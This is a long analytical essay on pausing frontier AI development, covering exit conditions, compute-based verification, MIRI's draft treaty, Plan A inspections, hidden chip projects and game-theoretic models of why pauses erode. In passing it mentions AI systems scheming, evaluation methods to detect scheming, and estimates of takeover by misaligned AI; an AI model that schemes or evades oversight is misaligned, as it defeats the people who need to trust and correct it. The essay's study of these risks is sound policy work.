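In the other study, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, to test judgement. They asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for an experienced human. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

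TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have worked, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. The human score also isn't very high, given that researchers had talked through their disagreements about these pairs and then reported strong confidence. Researchers would presumably agree less often on harder choices.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests a way to connect the two kinds of work. AIs that are good at experiments could do a lot of work on the methods people use to evaluate AI research, including ways to detect scheming. Better evaluation would make it safer to give AI the fuzzier tasks. This seems the most promising answer to the problem of undetected errors, and the results on the ten faults make it more plausible. Humans would still have to decide when an evaluation method is good enough to rely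 on.

### Other uses of the time

The most obvious alternative is to leave the research to humans. They would not have to trust an AI's work, and some would need hardly any compute. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the most promising research is theoretical, will have little use for big data centres for decades, and would lose nothing if the world had far fewer chips. The main doubt is whether humans would be fast enough. If Kokotajlo is right that ten years of human effort probably isn't enough, this plan needs a much longer pause than Plan A does. The people doing theory also might not discover that they were on the wrong track until someone built the actual system.

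Enhancing human intelligence is meant to get around the shortage of good researchers. Another commenter in the same discussion said the world should use the extra decades from a full shutdown to do exactly this. The commenter thought that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and that much smarter people would have options nobody has thought of yet. On this view, humanity today is in a state comparable to being drunk or tired, when nobody would want to make an irreversible life decision.

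A member of the scenario's team replied that raising the whole population by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, would take at least 40 years and probably more than 60. Smarter people might not be more careful, either, since many very clever people already work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The biology is also unpromising in the short run. Someone who co-wrote an earlier proposal to edit adults' genes said in the thread that it had been far too optimistic. That person now thinks editing embryos is more likely to work, within a couple of decades, but the children would then have to grow up.

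Whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain as software, might be a shortcut. Human minds could then work at AI speeds, and nobody would need to rely on an AI's judgement. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough notes by two of the authors, includes a very low-confidence guess that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars, so the enhancement plan would still depend on capable AI.

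A pause could also give the rest of society time to prepare. Alignment doesn't replace the wages of people who lose their jobs to AI, or stop a few companies from becoming far too powerful. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants the world to be ready when superintelligence comes. In its scenario, governments pay every citizen a dividend from AI's profits, and voters have honest AI advisers that help them see through propaganda.

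But Plan A would itself upend society. The economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and by the late 2030s fewer than one American in five has a job. Kokotajlo expects people to find the period "very bewildering and scary". Someone who mainly wants time for society to adapt should probably prefer a slower plan. One commenter was willing to wait a century, hoping that by 2126 the great powers would get on as well as France and Germany do now. That hope is reasonable, but the past hundred years also included a world war and the invention of nuclear weapons.

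### What would have to be true before the pause could end

An exit condition is whatever must be true before a pause may end. Plan A mostly relies on safety cases, which are documented arguments, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough to build or release. A safety case can draw on any kind of evidence and can set a different standard for each system. This flexibility is also a weakness, because somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. Plan A also discusses how things might go if regulators approved a flawed safety case.

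Politics would affect the decision too. Kokotajlo would lengthen the pause if alignment was going badly, if society was in chaos, or if the deal looked stable enough to last. He would shorten it if alignment looked good and the deal seemed about to collapse. Shortening the pause before a collapse makes sense, since an orderly restart is better than a sudden race. But regulators would then feel the most pressure to accept a safety case when they had the least time to examine it.

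A formal proof would be much harder to dispute. In Alexander's best case, today's AIs give way to a more mathematical kind, and researchers prove that the new kind is aligned or at least that it will accept correction. A computer can check every step of such a proof but not whether the theorem is the right one, because people have to express "does what people want" in mathematics and make sure that the mathematical model matches the actual machine. A near-proof, which covers only some behaviour or depends on untested assumptions, leaves even more to judgement. Carlsmith's complaint about people who insist on a proof also applies here, because the wait could last long after further delay had become worse than the remaining risk.

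The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, set a less technical condition. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably. Requiring consensus makes it harder for a company to proceed with the approval of a few friendly experts, but consensus may take a very long time to reach. *AI 2040* has six authors, who agree about far more than most scientists do, yet their estimates of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C ranged from about 20% to about 70%.

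Public support is a different kind of requirement, since a majority can be wrong about whether a system is safe. The argument for requiring it is that everyone bears the risk, so a few experts and officials shouldn't be able to accept that risk on everyone's behalf. People might also reasonably refuse a perfectly safe system because they didn't want to live in the world it would create.

In his March 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith favours a series of approvals over a single long pause, to avoid one enormous decision. Developers would need permission for each step up in capability. Plan A's rising ceiling works similarly between 2030 and 2035. Regulators can learn from each step before allowing the next, and their evidence always comes from a system only slightly weaker than the proposed one. But they also have many more chances to make a mistake. If each of 20 approvals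 carried a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%.

One commenter on Plan A imagined how such decisions would go in an ordinary government office. In the scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient regulator has apparently approved it. Academics notice that the model also seems a little smarter, although standard benchmarks don't show it, and they complain that the paper is too vague to reconstruct the method fully. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre's effect on fish. By the time it has raised the matter with India, several other companies have probably copied the method. Then a test suggests that the method may make AIs more inclined to scheme, and the president has to decide whether to threaten war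 over a small rise in an obscure score. The commenter guessed that such regulation would slow progress in AI methods by at most a factor of two.

### Whether a pause needs a trusted judge

Someone has to judge whether developers have met any of these conditions. Regulators have to assess a safety case, and experts have to agree that a theorem describes the right thing. Even with consensus, someone has to decide who counts as a scientist and how much dissent is too much. Carlsmith's and Bostrom's break-even calculations can also serve as an exit condition, but only if someone can estimate how fast the risk is falling.

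Only a fixed date clearly removes the need for someone to judge when a pause should end. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 could have ended this way. But reaching the date doesn't show that it is safe to resume, so such a pause is useful only if the research happens to be finished by then or if people decide to extend it, which would again require someone's judgement.

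*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes the best argument against relying on a single trusted body. Such a body would need great technical expertise, and even if it had that expertise, trusting one group with so much would be risky. The paper instead favors having companies publish nearly all their research, so that rivals, academics and independent auditors could test one another's systems in the open. Each country would keep its own regulator, and because the regulators could see one another's rules, they could negotiate until the rules matched.

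This would make it much harder to corrupt or fool the judges, but it would also require more institutions. Governments would have to force companies to publish. They would also have to fund safety research, since a company gains little from discoveries that its competitors can copy immediately. After the public debate, a regulator would still have to say yes or no.

The same author's estimates show how much could depend on the regulators. The estimated chance of a great future is 95% if the world carries out ten years of Plan A as written, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown in which regulators cap compute but can't tell safety research from other AI research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and Lifland's figure for Plan A, which allows for worse ways of carrying it out, is only 42%. Still, if the first set is even roughly right, good judgement during the pause improves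 the odds more than the pause alone does.

So the delay view needs institutions that can last, although in principle they don't have to be permanent. If alignment took 11 years, an 11-year institution would do. But nobody can know the length in advance, and Plan A's promise to keep waiting if the research fails means little unless regulators could go on refusing for decades, through changes of government and against enormous commercial pressure. Plan A expects aligned AIs to take over the guarding eventually. Humans would still have to approve the handover, and they might be unable to reverse it if it turned out to be a mistake, whereas they could correct mistakes over earlier steps.

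## How a pause could be enforced and checked

A regulator who forbids a new AI system needs a way to find out whether a company or another country has built it anyway. Most of what goes into AI is hard to track. A trained model is a computer file, and a better training method is an idea that a researcher can take abroad. Chips are physical objects, so most detailed plans for a pause start with them.

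### Why compute is the usual point of control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, describes how the supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and probably only two or three factories can run the process that most of them need. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory. China is building its own supply chain, but for now inspectors could monitor most of the world's production by visiting a handful of sites.

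Large data centres are also hard to hide. The leading AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Their substations and power lines show up in satellite pictures, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends as one independent check among several. But public information is incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found over 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, an estimated 10% to 20% of those in existence. A full register would need sales records and inspectors with the power to enter buildings.

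Compute is also easy to measure. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how many FLOPs it will take, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting compute because a limit on capabilities could be applied only after the dangerous model existed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

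### What a limit on compute misses

The biggest weakness of a treaty's compute limits is that algorithms improve. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 FLOP what takes 10^24 today. Sixteen good AI chips, which might fit in an office, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Progress is also uneven. The transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress, and another jump like that could make the limits obsolete with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might hardly need special chips.

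Limits on training also don't restrict models that already exist. Scher and colleagues thought that in August 2025 no existing AI was obviously good enough at AI research to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly let people run existing models and watch for new training. That looks much less safe now that AI is helping to build its successors, as Amodei reported. Inspectors would probably also have to check what existing models were being used for, which is harder and much more intrusive.

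### MIRI's draft agreement

In MIRI's unusually specific draft from November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others and would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would do the daily work. Taiwan would accept inspections without formally signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

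The limits on training are:

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve in writing |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The main ban is strict enough that nobody could legally retrain DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could still use the model. The technical body could make exceptions to the ban for things like self-driving cars and medicine. Training runs in the middle band could use only methods from an approved list, partly because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

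Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists would own that many. The clusters would have to be kept in declared facilities open to inspection, although the owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training limits. A cluster of that size would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, whereas 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours.

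Small clusters are much harder to find than big ones. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. In their appendix, they don't expect countries to finish registering 16-chip clusters until the second year, well after the treaty's deadline. A cluster that small is slow, which makes the delay less serious unless somebody learns to train one model across many of them.

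This is one reason why the draft restricts research as well as chips. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better chips. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, stays legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, so it may be possible to monitor the most important researchers this way. These methods would be much worse at finding a few people working from home on an unusual idea, and Scher and colleagues admit that small projects could go unnoticed.

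Inside the declared data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the operator's reported work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow network cables, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. A data centre with a slow network could still serve customers but would be bad at training. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

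For suspected sites elsewhere, the draft relies on spies, satellites, whistleblowers with a right to asylum, and "challenge inspections". A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But a challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, and as long as the United States and China are the only members, either could refuse an inspection of its own territory. Either could presumably also block a finding that it had cheated. This seems a serious flaw in an agreement whose main purpose is to let two rivals check on each other.

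Members are supposed to start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence of a violation could act alone to stop the project, by launching a cyberattack, seizing the chips or bombing the data centre. The others would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite mixed precedents: the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The threat of force is credible against a small country. It is less clear that the United States would bomb a Chinese data centre, knowing that China could retaliate.

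### Plan A's inspections

Plan A has similar inspectors but lets AI advance. In *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China order chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors in the factories make sure they comply. The two governments trace existing chips through the makers' customer records. They then move nearly all chips, old and new, into licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side can audit the other's work. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

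Plan A would require companies to publish nearly all their research, which is almost the reverse of MIRI's restrictions. Outsiders could also run the same experiments as a company's own researchers, though model files and customer data would stay secret. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by someone who works at METR, which evaluates AI models, explains why this openness would make rules easier to write and check. METR had recently asked several companies about the risks from their models. It had to justify each question in advance, lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without ever seeing the blueprints.

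With openness, companies would also lose valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. People running a hidden project could read everything too. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter wanted the opposite policy, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading new methods. Secrecy might slow progress considerably, since much of the field grew out of freely published work. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories learned of a very efficient route to superintelligence. Both governments could then pursue it in secret, and neither could check on the other.

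That question is hard to answer under either policy. Plan A deals with this by getting most of its progress from extra chips and holding back dangerous new algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. It therefore needs to stop some research before anyone publishes the results, but openness is most useful for spotting research that has already happened.

Some people object to the monitoring itself. A chip's location reveals little about its owner, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the charge that tracking chips would create an Orwellian world. The stronger worry is that governments would read what the chips process. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that if most of the economy runs on AI, a government that can read AI traffic can read almost everything. Kokotajlo answered that the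 plan would still work if it allowed much more private use than the scenario does.

### What the missing 1.5% could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander assumes the worst case, that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses all of it to train a military AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that this AI would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. It would take that long because everyone else would have so many more chips.

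Alexander presents the percentage as a share of China's chips, but a passage from the project's analysis, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is about a share of the whole world's. It gives an 80% chance that a Chinese scheme starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. If China owned a seventh of the total, the upper figure would be nearly a tenth of China's chips, and the American auditors could be confident of finding only about 90% of them.

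The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project. By MIRI's arithmetic, a working cluster of that size would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 11 minutes. Plan A can tolerate this because its safety depends on the hidden project staying far behind the open ones. MIRI's treaty holds everyone near 2025 capabilities, so a hidden cluster would soon have the most capable AI in the world. This is why Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of missing chips as well as the percentage.

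The ten-year estimate also depends heavily on algorithms. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* estimated that 1.5 million such chips could do at least as much computation as 1.5 million human brains. If so, the hidden project might already have plenty of hardware and need only better algorithms. The commenter also asked what would stop the project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had banned. Nothing obviously would, although the project would have fewer researchers and less room to experiment. The post says that members of the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain. Its author thinks the danger would be much worse if the deal began after AI had automated coding, because the hidden project would start with better tools.

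### What works now and what someone still has to build

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the technology for several plans. These are some of the grades:

| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| High: no technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, setting a limit on training compute, shutting down chip factories in a way that others can confirm, giving whistleblowers a safe channel |
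| Medium: needs a lot of work | Gathering chips into declared data centres, inspecting working chip factories, protecting model files from thieves, deciding which research to ban |
| Low: no working prototype | Chips that report their location or enforce rules on their own use, AI auditors, models that nobody can retrain for a dangerous purpose |

The grades cover only technology. Tracking individual researchers' movements also gets a "high", though many countries would find it very hard to accept.

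Governments therefore already have most of what they need for a crude halt. They can find the large data centres, send people to them and order them to shut down. It is much harder for them to let useful work continue while stopping the rest, which takes either many trusted inspectors or chips that can check themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues want hardware with a built-in cap on computation, or chips that stop unless their owner renews a licence, but they concede that such devices aren't ready. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years. They think governments could add the devices to existing hardware in one or two years once the chips are in known places.

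If leaders wanted to act before then, a halt to chip production would be the easiest measure to check. An advanced factory is huge and fragile, and satellites and electricity records can show whether it is running. Barnett and colleagues note that AI compute is forecast to grow a hundredfold by 2030, so stopping production early would prevent most of the chips expected by then from being made. A halt would do nothing about the chips already in use, and smartphones and cars use chips from some of the same factories.

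Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that a pause needs hardware controls, tracking and law together, and would collapse if any one were missing. That seems too strong, because inspectors could enforce a short, complete shutdown without special hardware as long as both governments really wanted it. The hardware becomes essential when people want to keep using AI, or when inspections have to continue for so long that governments start to tire of the cost and intrusion.

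### A five-year pause or a permanent regime

The same register and inspectors could serve a five-year pause or a permanent regime. MIRI's draft has no end date, but it is meant to be temporary. Restrictions could end once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed about the methods, and governments had dealt with misuse. A country that withdraws must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

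Whether the treaty has an expiry date matters most when the two main powers disagree. Changing the draft treaty requires the council's consensus, so if China thought alignment was solved and the United States didn't, the restrictions would stay. If the treaty instead lapsed after five years unless both countries renewed it, either one could end the restrictions by declining to renew, even if the other wanted to keep them.

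The reviewers' jobs would also differ, because a five-year pause needs people who can judge near the end whether the research has worked, while a permanent regime needs people who can keep changing its limits as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a standing panel of experts that lowers the compute limit whenever a developer reaches a given benchmark score with less compute than before. The technical body MIRI proposes could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but would need the council's approval after 30 days. Neither arrangement would work for long if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate. At that rate, training would become 243 times more efficient in five years, so a permanent limit on compute would have to come with limits on research, though a government might risk leaving research alone during a short pause.

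Plan A leaves much of this to negotiation. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that countries sign treaties partly to avoid settling disputes this way, and that each side would also have the means to destroy the other's data centres. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, and that even this arrangement is better than no deal. Two leaders might well get through five years of occasional disputes like this, but under a permanent regime all their successors would have to do so too.

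Which countries need to join a pause depends on how quickly those outside it could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone, and that a joint pause with China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Even a five-year pause would therefore require controls on other countries, and a permanent regime would have to cover nearly all of them. Both plans offer other countries benefits, such as access to chips, but little say in decisions. Governments might accept that for a few years, but they would have more reason to demand a vote if the rules were permanent.

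Rules for approving new systems can be simple in a short pause. Regulators can apply a flat limit on training compute without judging whether a model is safe. Over decades, people will want new models for medicine, science and other uses, so regulators will need a way to license them. A regime meant to end in superintelligence also needs a rule for approving more powerful systems, such as Plan A's rising ceiling. A permanent ban on superintelligence needs a ceiling that stays fixed however good the developer's safety case is.

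The two kinds of regime would also treat chips differently. A country that expected to resume in five years would want to keep its data centres, but it could then restart quickly if the deal collapsed. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving the others much longer to stop it. MIRI's draft keeps the chips anyway, so that people can go on using existing AI.

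## Why a pause becomes harder to keep

A pause between rival countries lasts only while each would rather keep it than cheat. Carlsmith thinks this problem may look harder than it is because many people see the race to build AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

### Two countries deciding whether to race

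In Carlsmith's example, a country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If both go slowly, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones they would each have imposed. If the rival is going to rush, the country has good reason to rush too, because building superintelligence first means a lower risk of extinction and a world order it prefers. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is far too large an increase to accept for somewhat more influence.

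Carlsmith doesn't put values on the possible world orders, but it helps to add some. Say that extinction is worth 0 to a country, a world it leads is worth 1, a world its rival leads is worth 0.5, and a shared one is worth 0.75. If both countries see things this way and would be equally likely to win a race, the expected values for each are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.675 | 0.2 |
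| **Rush** | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Each country does best by doing the same as the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and must decide whether to trust one another or hunt a hare alone. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, so much depends on what each country expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Politicians who keep insisting that the other side will never stop could therefore cause the race they predict.

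Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on what governments value and believe. If a country thinks a world led by its rival would be hardly better than extinction (below about 0.11 on this scale), it should rush whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that doesn't believe in the risk at all is an even harder case, because it will rush regardless and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

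A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A pointed out that real countries have more than two choices. However low the agreement's limit was, a country could cheat by building something slightly more powerful, gaining an advantage for little extra risk. Someone replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them, which is true, but few governments would want to rely on that alone.

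### Gan's agreement game

Gan assumes the less hopeful case, a prisoner's dilemma, and works out whether monitoring could hold an agreement together. In the main example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one secretly advances, and 40% if both race. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the future at another 4. After subtracting the costs of development, a country gets:

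- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances

If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheating country's payoff is only 1.0. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better than keeping the agreement. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing.

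Gan and Carlsmith differ mostly in how dangerous they think cheating would be. If governments thought a secret advance carried more than a 34% risk of catastrophe, instead of 20%, successful cheating would be worth less than 2.5 in Gan's formula and no government would be tempted. Carlsmith's example uses 50%. Convincing governments that the danger is real might therefore help an agreement as much as hiring better inspectors.

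Gan's main result is that the agreement gets harder to keep even if nobody breaks it. The country in second place starts six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The later a country starts cheating, the more compute it has to make the same amount of progress.

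| Months into the pause | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Value of the pause to each country after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to discover cheating before it succeeds. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months and the cost of monitoring uses up everything the countries gain from the pause. Enough inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for them. The leader is as far ahead as on the first day, so anyone watching only the size of the lead would miss the problem.

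A fixed standard for inspectors fails for the same reason. A promise to detect any cheating within a year is only just good enough at the start. If a country starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the country overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

This early limit matters because longer pauses are much safer in the model. The risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a joint pause of 12 months, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. Those figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country also finishes, with its usual, weaker safety research, the risk is 79% even after a 24-month pause.

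### How much the date can move

Month 18.9 depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last date at which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | Month 10.9 |
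| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The second country has as much compute as the leader | Never worth starting |

Verified safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. Gan supposes that it cuts the risk under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, so both countries have less reason to cheat and are willing to pay for more monitoring. The calculation stops at month 31.8, but the agreement doesn't fail then. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheating country could no longer catch up before everyone restarts anyway. In a longer pause, the same trend would put the agreement's limit at roughly month 36.

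Plan A's long pause lasts 60 months, from 2035 to 2040, well past all of these dates. The comparison is loose, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate software engineering and Plan A's begins when AI matches top experts in every field. But the United States and China would also be more alike by then, having published their research and raised the ceiling together, and Gan finds that agreements between similar countries are harder to keep. If two countries have equally good AI, one that cheats is ahead from the first day, so how long the agreement lasts depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Two equal countries would keep the agreement until month 12.4 if the decisive lead were 12 months of full-speed progress, but would never start if it were six. Plan A would therefore need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, slower growth in compute, or a bigger reward for cooperating.

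The exact dates deserve little confidence because Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, as the paper acknowledges. The game also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory. In Gan's simulation, a second-placed country that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches expert-level AI first. This kind of cheating would therefore not be decisive if reaching that level first matters most. Inspectors' findings in the game are always true and public, whereas real intelligence is often ambiguous. On the other hand, Gan leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which might make cooperation easier by giving each side more to lose.

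The result also depends on how much governments fear a race. The game's risks of 10%, 20% and 40% are lower than those in Gan's simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With the simulation's figures, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, but by month 10.4 monitoring is too expensive. If full-speed development instead carries a 25% risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only 0.1 months. In this model, governments have to fear a race enough to find a pause worthwhile, but not so much that they would refuse to race against a cheat.

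The direction of the trend seems solid. If compute keeps growing while AI development is paused, violating the pause will take less and less time, and monitoring that was adequate in the first year won't be by the third.

### Better algorithms and leaked secrets

Better algorithms also make a pause harder to keep. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms kept improving at close to the historical rate of threefold a year, a hidden project with 10% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, since fewer people would work on algorithms and they would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does the research itself could speed it up again.

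Governments would also suspect each other of working on algorithms in secret, because inspectors can't easily rule it out. Carlsmith worries that each would then do its own secret research in case the others were doing the same. The race would continue where chip inspectors couldn't see it, and the suspicion might lead a country to leave the agreement early or never sign it.

An agreement that lets AI advance under supervision is also difficult because developers must reveal secrets to show that their systems are safe. Within one country, a company can show them to a regulator that has no AI of its own and keeps them confidential. An international regulator would have Chinese and American staff, and each government would assume that anything it submitted in a safety case would soon reach the other's secret AI project. More detailed safety evidence would therefore give more help to a government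 that was cheating. A simple halt avoids this problem but provides no way to approve safer systems.

Physical evidence would still help for a while. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that even a data centre inside a mountain would need power lines, and burying them is expensive and hard to conceal. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably be confident of stopping dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

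### Treaties that governments abandoned

A government can stop wanting an agreement even if inspections work perfectly. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A neglects this problem. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would least like to make. If the agreement preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Any agreement they reached would come under strain as technology, leaders and the balance of power changed.

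According to Friedman, Plan A estimates a 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, that is a little over 6% a year, or about 28% over five years, and only about 4% of such deals would still be in good shape after 50 years. The rate wouldn't stay constant, and a deal that survived its first decade might well become sturdier, but the estimate shows why Plan A doesn't rely on a very long pause.

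In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander supports the same conclusion with two precedents. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for "a good few decades", while the Iran nuclear deal "barely made it two years". His account is roughly right. The first START treaty dates from 1991 and expired in 2009. New START took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026, though Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Governments concluded the Iran deal in July 2015 and began carrying it out in January 2016. The United States left in May 2018, a little over two years after the deal took effect and nearly three after it was agreed.

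Neither the Iran deal nor New START ended because inspectors caught someone building forbidden weapons. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's main limits when a new American president withdrew from it, and Iran began to exceed those limits the following year. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Better monitoring equipment would not have saved either agreement, which supports Friedman's point.

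In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI draws a more hopeful lesson from START, using it as an example of rivals agreeing to rules that each could verify. That lesson is also fair, since two countries with thousands of warheads aimed at each other let in foreign inspectors for much of three decades. An AI pause that lasted as long would be a great success.

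But START was easier to make work, because a few hidden missiles would hardly have mattered among thousands, and a stored missile doesn't become more powerful every six months. Carlsmith mentions a closer and more worrying precedent, the convention that banned biological weapons without effective verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years while it was a party to the convention. Gan cites the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It is still in force, but industry had workable substitutes, and nobody could have used a secret stock of the banned chemicals to dominate the world.

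### What happens when the limits end

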